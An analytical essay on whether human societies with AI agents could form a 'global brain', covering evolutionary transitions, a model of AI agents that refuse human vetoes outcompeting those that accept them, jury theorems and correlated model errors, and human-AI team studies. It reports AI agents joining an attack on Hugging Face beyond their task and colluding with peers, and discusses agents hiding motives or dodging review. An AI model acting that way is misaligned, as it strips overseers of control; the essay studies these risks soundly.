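Biologists disagree about whether human societies have already gone through an evolutionary transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a 2023 theme issue, sets out several views. Andersson and Czárán propose that a closed group of people together with its culture became a kind of early organism more than half a million years ago, and possibly as long as two million years ago. Carmel thinks entire societies are gradually becoming crude organisms. Rainey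 puts the transition in the future and considers a human version of the insect colony "highly improbable". The criteria for a transition are too loose to support a forecast, since experts can place the same event two million years ago or in the future.

In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a published response to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) accepts their framework and asks what more it would take for the human-AI combination to be a *cognitive* individual, meaning something with a mind of its own. The difference between evolutionary and cognitive individuals matters because the emergence claim is about intelligence. An oak tree is an evolutionary individual with little if any ability to think. A global network might be able to solve problems as one system without being able to reproduce as one.

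### How the parts fared

Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria. The lineage has done extremely well, since nearly every complex cell contains mitochondria or their descendants. But they have lost most of their genes, many of which moved to the cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria keep 37 genes and depend on the nucleus for nearly all their proteins. The cell also controls which mitochondria are passed on, and those in sperm almost never reach the next generation.

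Worker honeybees get food, warmth and defence from the colony. In summer they live for about six weeks, while the queen can live for years, and a worker that stings a mammal usually dies. Natural selection can favour these sacrifices because the workers are the queen's daughters, and a colony that prospers raises more of their relatives. Body cells are an even clearer case because they are nearly identical genetically. When a red blood cell gives up its nucleus, the body's reproductive cells can still pass on the same genes.

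People would not get that compensation. They are not clones of one another and share no genes with AI, so they have no evolutionary reason to sacrifice themselves to the network. They can also notice what is happening, organise and refuse, which mitochondria could not. The precedents therefore do not show that a global brain would use people up, but they do show that a transition can succeed completely by the biologists' own standard while the parts lose all control over what happens to them.

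According to a press release on the *PNAS* article, carried by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, many great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy" but led to more complex and stable organisation. That is a fair description of the biology, but for people, autonomy is close to what this debate calls a real say over the future, and the stability of the whole does not replace it. Mitochondria are the closest precedent for an unrelated partner joining such a system, and their history suggests that humanity could survive inside one for a very long time with no say in it.

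### Two networks and a human veto

A calculation shows why suppressing competition matters. Suppose two networks each contain 100 AI agents. In the first network, 80 agents accept human vetoes, meaning a person can stop what they are doing. In the second, only 20 do. Waiting for approval reduces an agent's growth, the number of its copies running in the next round, by 10 percent. But the first network is more trustworthy and wins more business, so both kinds of agent grow 1.5 times as fast there as in the second.

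In the first network, agents that refuse vetoes multiply by a factor of 1.5 and agents that accept them by 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9). In the second, the factors are 1 and 0.9. After one round, the first network has 108 accepting agents (80 × 1.35) and 30 refusing ones (20 × 1.5), and the second has 18 and 80. Across both networks, 126 of 236 agents now accept vetoes, or 53.4 percent, up from 50.

Competition between the networks produced this gain. If both networks grew at the same rate, the first would have 72 accepting and 20 refusing agents, and the second would again have 18 and 80. The accepting share would then fall to 90 out of 190, or 47.4 percent.

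Acceptance fell inside both networks, from 80 to 78.3 percent in the first and from 20 to 18.4 percent in the second. The encouraging rise in the overall share happened only because the network with the higher acceptance rate became a larger part of the total. That can't go on indefinitely. Once nearly all agents belong to the first network, the overall share will fall along with the share inside it.

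| Round | Accepting share in the first network | Accepting share overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 78.3% | 53.4% |
| 6 | 68.0% | 61.7% |
| 13 | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| 30 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Acceptance peaks in the sixth round and then dies out. A bigger advantage for the first network would not save it. The first network starts with four accepting agents for every one that refuses, and after *n* rounds the ratio is

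(80 × 1.35^*n*) / (20 × 1.5^*n*) = 4 × 0.9^*n*.

The network's advantage of 1.5 multiplies both kinds of agent equally, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. Even if the first network grew a hundred times as fast as the second, the ratio inside the first would shrink by a tenth every round.

To stop the decline, the network has to reduce the growth of agents that refuse vetoes from 1.5 to 1.35 or less. Inspectors would only need to catch and delete one refusing agent in ten each round, which would bring the average growth of refusing agents to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, the same as that of accepting ones. Deleting a larger share would make acceptance spread. But agents that refuse vetoes may also be good at avoiding inspectors, in which case catching enough of them would take more effort.

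Another natural check on cheating is that most animals begin as a single cell, so a cheating cell lineage usually dies with the body it arose in. Networks could have a similar check if new ones regularly formed from a few accepting agents and replaced the old ones before refusal took over. A single global brain lacks this check because it neither produces new networks nor competes with others. Bees also had millions of colonies in which to evolve policing, where workers eat eggs laid by other workers, whereas people would have to design the restraints on a global network without another to compare it with.

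The example simplifies a lot by assuming that agents pass on their attitude to vetoes unchanged and that accepting a veto always puts an agent at a disadvantage. The second assumption matters more, because the people who buy and run agents could reverse it. If customers strongly preferred agents they could stop, accepting vetoes would be an advantage, and the problem would disappear without any police.

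### When selection would make AI selfish

Heylighen thinks that this is roughly the present situation, since people keep the AI systems that are useful to them. He warns about agents that can grow and reproduce on their own. If their copies vary, selection may favour "virality", the tendency to produce as many copies as possible, whether or not the copies are useful to anyone. For example, such agents might need electricity to make more copies and begin to compete with people for it. The result would be a parasite like a computer virus, but much more dangerous because it could think and adapt. He concludes that giving AI agents the ability to replicate is probably a bad idea.

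*The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, draws the same distinction at greater length in reply to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that competition will breed selfish, power-seeking AI. Hendrycks relies on three standard conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI can meet all three, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and have killed or refused to breed from those that bit people. Boudry and Friederich therefore focus on who controls reproduction. They consider AI domesticated as long as people decide which systems to develop and release. If AI systems begin to copy themselves without supervision, they have "gone feral", and Boudry and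 Friederich then share Hendrycks's fears.

They note that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed lethal AI on purpose. They also don't think that market competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators ground them. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has far more uses and its workings are more obscure, but they see no reason why either difference should breed selfishness in particular.

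The comparison with airlines works where customers can tell good products from bad. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when buyers can't do this. Twenty copies of one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. In one market, agents earned money for any answer, right or wrong, and paid for each token (piece of text) they produced. Over ten runs, average accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. In another market, which fined wrong answers and did not charge for text, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent.

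No agent knew the rules or received any feedback, so none of them could have been scheming. Writing out the steps of a sum took text, which cost money, and the agents that skipped the steps survived. By the end, their instructions included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without selection, in which accuracy drifted up to 67 percent, so random rewording cannot explain the collapse.

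The experiment is small and artificial, and the researchers deliberately built the selection into it. But it limits how reassuring domestication is. People set the rules of the market and controlled all the copying, and they still bred out a quality they would normally want, because their rules did not reward it. The human veto in the two networks could disappear in the same way, without any agent becoming selfish, just because it takes time and nobody rewards it.

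In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They fear a new major transition in which AI dominates or replaces people. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that today's AI has no drives and is fully domesticated. He also reports their objection that as AI grows more complex, people will be able to judge it only by its outward behaviour, and answers that dog breeders always worked that way. But an AI system, unlike a dog, might know what its breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich say that an AI would hide its motives from its selectors only if it were already selfish. That seems hasty, since an agent might also hide something because being found out would prevent it from finishing its task.

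Boudry finds some comfort in the fact that parasites almost never kill off their host populations, but a population can survive a parasite that is disastrous for most of its members. Australia's rabbits survived the myxoma virus, which people released in 1950 to control them, but it first killed the great majority of those it infected.

The two sides hold similar views on policy. Boudry supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". This is hard to reconcile with a global brain in which no one is in control. Bees show that a group can police reproduction without a central authority, so decentralised restraint is possible in principle. But in an AI network it would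 have to work against agents that can rewrite themselves. Until someone shows that it can, a network is safer if identifiable people decide what gets copied.

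## Mathematical models of when a group is wiser than its members

Engineers might build a global brain even if natural selection never produces one, and supporters expect it to be wiser than any of its members. Mathematicians have worked out several conditions under which a group is wiser in this way. These conditions are demanding, and they concern getting the right answer, which is only part of what people would want from a protector.

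### Majorities

The oldest result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Every member has the same chance of being right, which is better than half. The members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake gives no clue to whether another will make it. Under these conditions, a larger group is right more often than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as it grows.

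If each member of a three-person group is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The same calculation gives about 75 percent for 11 members and 98 percent for 101. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Over many tosses, the share of heads settles near 60 percent, so it hardly ever falls below half.

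The theorem also implies that a group does worse than its members when they are wrong more often than right. If each member is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of 101 members is right about 2 percent of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls differences in ability the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. If an expert who is right 90 percent of the time starts deciding by majority vote with two independent novices who are each right 60 percent of the time, accuracy falls to 79 percent. It would take about forty independent novices, voting without the expert, to match the expert's accuracy.

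### Averages

Many questions have numerical answers rather than two options to choose between. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their estimates are 80, 110 and 125. The average is 105, so the group's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The variance of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from 105, is (625 + 25 + 400) / 3 = 350. The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance, 375 − 350 = 25.

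This always happens. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

The derivation splits each person's error into the difference between their estimate and the group's average and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring the sum of these differences and averaging over all the people gives the variance of the estimates plus the group's squared error. The cross term is zero because differences above and below the average cancel out.

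Since a variance can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average member's, though it can be larger than the best member's. The identity doesn't mean that adding diversity makes a group more accurate, because it holds for any set of guesses. If the first person says 50 instead of 80, the variance triples to 1,050, but the group's average moves to 95 and its squared error is still 25, because the worse guess raises the members' average squared error by as much as it raises the variance.

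Averaging also does not reduce an error that everyone shares. If all three original estimates were 30 higher, their variance would still be 350, but the group's squared error would rise from 25 to 1,225.

### Diversity against ability

In 2004 Page and the economist Lu Hong published a stronger claim, that a diverse group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best ones. They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each agent was a short program with three different step sizes between 1 and 20. It checked the values that many places ahead, moved when it found a higher one, and stopped when none of its steps helped. The next agent then continued from that position. There were 6,840 possible agents (20 × 19 × 18), and a team of ten picked at random did better than a team of the ten best.

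Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that every agent sometimes gets stuck when it works alone, and that wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, some other agent can make further progress. It also assumes that extra copies of an agent add nothing.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. She illustrated the proof with six agents and a die. Fifty rolls pick fifty agents, who almost certainly include all six kinds and so, by assumption, always find the best solution. Another 10,000 rolls pick 10,000 agents, and the "best fifty" are all copies of the best agent, which by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The first group wins because of these assumptions. Page had applied the theorem to choosing 200 employees from thousands of applicants,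 but Thompson pointed out that employers can't clone applicants the way the proof copies agents.

She reproduced the simulation result but rejected the explanation that diversity caused it. If it did, the most diverse teams should do best, but the teams she built with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She also noted that the best method for this problem is to look at all 2,000 values.

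Thompson is right that the theorem can't support a general claim that diversity beats ability. But the cloning it relies on, which is absurd for hiring, is normal for AI, since a company can run the same model a million times. Fifty identical copies of a very good program get stuck in the same places as one copy. This is a sensible warning about networks of AI agents, though it doesn't depend on the theorem. Language models add some randomness to their answers, so their copies are not quite identical, and how much extra copies help depends on how often they make mistakes together.

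### What shared errors do

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if members' errors are unrelated and 1 if members always go wrong together. Suppose *n* members each make errors with variance *v*, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*. The variance of their total error has *n* terms of size *v*, one for each member, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size *rv*, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the group's average:

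*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

A group of *m* independent members would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A group of 1,000 members with a correlation of 0.2 has the averaging power of 1,000 / 200.8, or about five independent members. A billion such members would also count as about five, because the formula never exceeds 1/*r*, which is five here. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, whose 1965 correction was for clustered survey samples. For example, ten people from one street tell a pollster less than ten people from across the country.

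The "effective number" describes how much an average varies, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that using it in Condorcet's theorem can mislead. Suppose each vote is right 60 percent of the time, and all members copy one shared vote on a random fifth of questions but vote independently on the rest. The correlation is 0.2, so the effective number is at most five, and five independent members would give a correct majority 68 percent of the time. Yet a very large group of this kind is right 92 percent of the time, because its majority is almost always right on the four-fifths of questions where members vote independently.

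The same correlation can also leave a large group no more accurate than a coin flip. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with members right 82 percent of the time, and half are misleading, with members right 38 percent of the time. Members' average accuracy is again 60 percent, and the correlation is about 0.2. But the majority vote of a large group gets the easy questions right and the misleading ones wrong, so it is right only half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule that the error rate of a very large group is the share of questions on which shared circumstances push its members' accuracy below 50 percent.

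Every group in this table has members who are right 60 percent of the time on average:

| How the errors arise | 11 members | 101 members | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| All copy one vote on a fifth of questions | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| Members 70% right on three-quarters of questions, 30% on the rest | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| Members 82% right on half of questions, 38% on the rest | 60% | 50% | 50% |

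The third row illustrates a more realistic jury theorem by the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. It requires that members' accuracy be above 50 percent by any given margin at least as often as it is below 50 percent by that margin. This row probably describes people who share newspapers, schools and a language better than the first one does, and in it a billion people are about as accurate as eleven independent ones. Secret ballots don't solve the problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters who have never met still make related errors if they saw the same misleading evidence.

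### Many copies of a few models

AI agents have much more in common than people who read the same newspapers, since a few companies train the leading models on largely the same text. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), when someone repeatedly asks one model the same question and takes the most common answer, accuracy levels off as the number of repetitions grows, at the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right.

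Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could count as more than 2.6. The majority was right 72 percent of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges of the same ability would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Human annotators counted as 5.8 independent judges, although the comparison somewhat favours people because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

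Better ways of counting votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy. This makes sense, because no weighting can select an answer that the panel never gave. Sometimes a member does give the right answer, but the group can't identify it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, because the models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong answer.

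Suppose 800 billion agents run on five models in equal numbers, with a correlation of 0.9 between copies of the same model and Kohli's 0.39 between different models. Two agents picked at random share a model one time in five, so the average correlation is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.39, or about 0.49. Averaging the answers of all 800 billion would then reduce error only about as much as averaging those of two independent agents. With a hundred models instead of five, the equivalent number of independent agents would rise only to about two and a half, because most of the average correlation comes from pairs of agents on different models.

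Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Discussion can make the problem worse. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, after thirty copies of a model debated hard multiple-choice questions, their answers had no more variety than one copy's. Of the remedies the researchers tested, only mixing different families of models raised this limit.

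Shared errors also weaken the safeguard that Evans and colleagues propose, in which AI systems with different values check one another. In one of their examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm for bias. Suppose each system misses 10 percent of problems. If their errors are independent, both miss the same problem 1 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, this rises to 4.5 percent (0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09). The audit is still worth having, because one system alone would miss 10 percent.

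These calculations apply to judgements, where agents all answer the same question, and not to work that agents divide among themselves. A thousand copies of one model can translate a thousand books even if they all make the same errors.

### Heylighen's offer network

Heylighen's most detailed plan for a global brain is of this second kind, because it coordinates work instead of counting votes. In *The offer network protocol* (2016), he developed Goertzel's idea of an economy that matches what people offer with what others need, without relying on money. For example, a mechanic wants bread, a baker wants flour and a miller wants a machine repaired. No two of them can swap, but all three can trade in a circle. The protocol would look for such arrangements among all the people, machines and natural systems on Earth. Heylighen calls them self-sustaining subnetworks, and the members of each one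 produce everything they consume.

The basic unit in Heylighen's *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* is a rule that links a condition to a result, such as "flour and an oven give bread". A need is a rule with its condition missing, "? gives bread". Software can work backwards from the need, from bread to flour to grain, until it reaches something that somebody offers. It can also work forwards from an offer to somebody who wants the result. Each rule has a strength between 0 and 1, which rises when the rule succeeds. For a need, the strength represents its importance compared with other needs.

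Heylighen expects the platform to tackle nearly all practical and theoretical problems, but he describes the mathematics as a sketch of the elements of a foundation, followed by a roadmap for building the system. He specifies the system but does not prove that people would be better off with it.

The simulations were also modest. SingularityNET, an AI project that Goertzel founded, describes its tests in *Decentralized computing in OfferNet(s)*. Each simulated exchange had one demand and one offer. The software represented each item as a number between 0 and 1 and treated items with similar numbers as interchangeable. The first experiment compared how long a central search and a decentralised one took to find possible trades. It did not yet include the step in which agents carry out a trade. A later series, SingularityNET's *Experiment 3*, had 800 agents, and the program crashed after 23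 simulations. The tests therefore examined whether software could find matches and did not model effects on anyone's wealth or safety.

A working offer network could still do a lot of good by reducing waste and reaching people who have no money. But a pure barter network would exclude people who have nothing to offer, and there may be more of them as AI agents take over paid work.

Heylighen also adds the important restriction that desires should not be "mutually inconsistent". His examples of conflict are two people who want the same property, and farmers who want to clear a forest that others want to save. He expects the network to find a compromise or a solution that suits everyone. Where no such solution exists, the result depends on the strength the network assigns to each desire, and setting those strengths is a political decision.

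### Right answers to whose question?

The theorems about voting and searching avoid this difficulty by assuming a shared goal. In Condorcet's theorem, all the voters are looking for the same correct answer. The diversity prediction theorem requires one true value, and Hong and Page's agents all climb towards the same highest point. Assuming a shared goal is reasonable when doctors vote on whether a drug works, but not when patients vote on who should get the last dose, even if every patient knows what is best for them.

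The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that questions about values might have correct answers too, in which case a jury theorem could apply to them. For example, there may be a correct answer about which policy best protects human interests. But a network could find that answer and still not act on it, or use its accurate judgment to do harm, if most of its members wanted something else.

If 800 billion AI agents join the eight billion people that Evans and colleagues mention, and every participant has one vote, people would hold 0.99 percent of the votes. With eight trillion agents, they would hold 0.1 percent.

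How much power this gives people depends on whether the agents vote independently. If 800 billion agents each tossed a coin, the gap between the two sides would typically be about 900,000 votes, the square root of 800 billion. Ten million people who voted together could then decide almost every question. But if the agents run on five models and each model's copies vote as a bloc of 160 billion, the gap is never smaller than 160 billion. All eight billion people, with 1 percent of the votes, could then vote the same way and never change a result. The same correlation also makes agents poor at catching one another's errors.

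AI agents can influence a group's results without having a formal vote. Under Heylighen and Bollen's algorithm for weighting web links, for example, agents that did 99 percent of the reading would also have 99 percent of the influence on the links.

### Weighted votes and vetoes

One remedy is to count human votes more heavily. With 100 agents for every person, each human vote would need a weight of 100 just to give people half the total vote. A fixed weight would also have less effect as the number of agents grew, so guaranteeing people a fixed share of the vote would be better, as some parliaments do with a second chamber.

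This gives agents a strong reason to pass as human. If even 1 percent of the 800 billion succeeded, they would hold half the votes counted as human. The network would therefore need a reliable way to check who is a person, and whoever ran the checks would have considerable power.

Giving people extra weight may also make the group less accurate. For independent voters on a factual question, the best weights are proportional to the logarithm of each voter's odds of being right. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and a person who is right 60 percent of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the agent should get about 5.4 times the person's weight, not one hundredth of it. But the formula assumes independent errors, and copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so 100 copies together should get not much more weight than one.

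An old version of this dispute is about whether the best-informed citizens should rule. The philosopher David Estlund, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, grants that some people may be better judges than others, but replies that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those who lose their vote could rightly object. This reply would be weaker against AI agents with a long public record of being right. A better defence of human votes is that people are entitled to a say in their own future even when somebody else would choose more accurately. The network could then weight votes by accuracy when the question is factual and leave questions of value to people, although real decisions usually mix the two. For example, whether to close schools during an epidemic depends both on how fast the disease will spread and on what people value.

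The other remedy is a veto. Suppose the network makes 100 proposals, of which 90 would help people and 10 would harm them, and a human assembly has a 75% chance of judging each one correctly. On average the assembly blocks 7.5 harmful proposals, but also 22.5 helpful ones. The veto is worth having if a harmful proposal does more than three times as much damage as a helpful one does good. That is surely true of proposals that could kill everyone, but probably not of routine ones such as changes to bus timetables. So a veto is best kept for decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

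People couldn't review every decision AI agents make. With 100 agents per person and ten decisions per agent per day, every person on Earth would have 1,000 decisions a day to approve. At thirty seconds each, that would take more than eight hours. Something has to choose which decisions people see, and if an AI system chooses, it can avoid a human veto by not submitting a decision for review.

Giving every person a veto would not work either. If one person in a million objected to a typical proposal, it would meet 8,000 vetoes and fail. The veto has to belong to a body that decides by some kind of vote, which brings back the question of whether its members' errors are independent. If the members all ask the same few models for advice, they will tend to approve the mistakes those models make.

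A veto also can only block actions. If the network gradually stopped growing food for people, they might have no proposal to reject. To protect people against neglect, someone would need the power to make the network act, and the money, land or machines to back it up.

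## Experiments with groups of people and AI systems

The theorems about groups assume conditions that real groups may not meet. Experiments can test whether they do, and in recent years researchers have run hundreds of studies in which people work with AI systems. The case for a global brain would be stronger if experiments showed that groups have an intelligence of their own and that people and machines do better together than either does alone.

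### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations, then played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single statistical factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18 percent.

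A group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with its success at draughts. The average intelligence of its members correlated at 0.18, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members each, found almost the same pattern.

Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and lower when a few people did most of the talking. Evans and colleagues cite the study to support their view that intelligence depends on interaction. But *c* only measures how a group performs relative to other groups, so a group could have the highest *c* in the sample and still do worse than its cleverest member working alone.

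It isn't certain that *c* exists, either. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that low effort had inflated it, because groups that barely try do badly at everything, which makes unrelated tasks look related. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to the criticism in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, then pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor. How the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

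Riedl's team was not independent of the original study, since it also included Woolley and Malone. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. Across eight samples, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, so it explained about 7 percent of the differences between groups (0.26²), compared with 27 percent for draughts in the original study.

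Even supporters of a general group ability now describe a more complicated structure. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed data from 1,356 groups and placed separate abilities for memory, attention and reasoning beneath the general one. Rowe, Hattie and Munro, in *High-performing teams*, found two factors in groups of students where the theory predicts one. The way a group works together probably does affect its results, but a single "group intelligence" is too poorly established to support the emergence claim. The groups were also very small and entirely human.

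### People with AI against the better of the two

A doctor who uses AI can do better than one who doesn't and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 to compare people using AI with each partner alone. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but fell short of whichever partner did better alone by 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would be at the 74th percentile of unaided people and the 41st percentile of the better partner.

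The outcome depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. One set of experiments used the same kind of participants and the same screen layout for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people advised by the AI 69 percent, so the advised people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.19 × 0.27), so these people were choosing between the two answers very well.

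Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. This is plausible, and it gives reason to doubt that people will remain useful partners as AI improves. People gained most from AI where it was better than they were, but in those cases their involvement also made the result worse than the AI's alone.

Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as texts and images, than at choosing between fixed options. The average effect for creative tasks was slightly positive, but it came from only 34 of the 370 comparisons, and the true effect could be zero. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final choice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance, which is the division of labour that supporters of a global brain expect.

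The baseline is also demanding because researchers learn which partner was better only after the experiment, while a hospital has to decide in advance whether to trust its doctors or its software. Picking the higher of two noisy averages makes the chosen partner look slightly better than it is.

### What newer models have changed

Most of those experiments used older AI systems that sorted images or predicted outcomes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of the agents' work. By October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35.

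The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 when a few outlying experiments are excluded. The estimate is also based on only 171 comparisons, because most researchers did not test the AI by itself. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the studies.

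A trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), discussed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), shows how far doctors using AI can fall short of the AI alone. The doctors scored 74 percent on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

People did better in a contest that Luo, Du and colleagues ran in October 2025 and describe in *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026). In it, 29 teams, totalling 80 people, worked on 17 data problems from fields such as insurance and healthcare, using any AI tools they liked. The best AI system working alone would have come ninth, and Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential. But the teams had ten days, whereas the coding agents had ten minutes per problem, or less than three hours in total. The organisers had also designed the problems so that generic methods would do badly. The contest shows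 that good teams could beat AI agents that had very little time, but it is little evidence of how well the agents would do with ten days.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful explanation for the poor averages. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session without learning which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its advice. Results were clearly worse when the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, perhaps because people find a persuasive explanation hard to resist when they can't check it.

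| Experiments on people with AI | Against the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2020–2023 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
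| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Generative AI, to October 2026 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The feedback result is tentative because the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero and no experiment assigned feedback at random. Still, the result fits what psychologists know about learning, and a randomized experiment to test it would be cheap.

Organisation seems to matter as well. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions of teamwork on data problems, using simulated people, and found that adding collaborators without coordination could lower performance. Results improved when teams had a shared memory and a rule that certain actions needed a designated member's approval. This is mildly encouraging for human vetoes, since teams could require approval and still perform better.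 But the finding may not hold for real people, who get tired of approving things.

AI systems are often worse teammates than their individual ability suggests. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 240 tasks in which a scripted teammate caused a problem. Each model was scored only on tasks it could solve alone, so that a failure reflected its teamwork. The best score was 82 out of 100. Leading models almost always refused unsafe shortcuts and reported misconduct. But when an upset teammate who held a key fact withdrew, they brought the teammate back and got the answer only 45 percent of the time. The other teammates were also AI systems, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the models work with people.

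Good teamwork among agents can be a danger. Wu and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test and joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. The evaluation organisation METR attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'", so more cooperative agents would have made the attack worse.

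### Forecasts and the loss of variety

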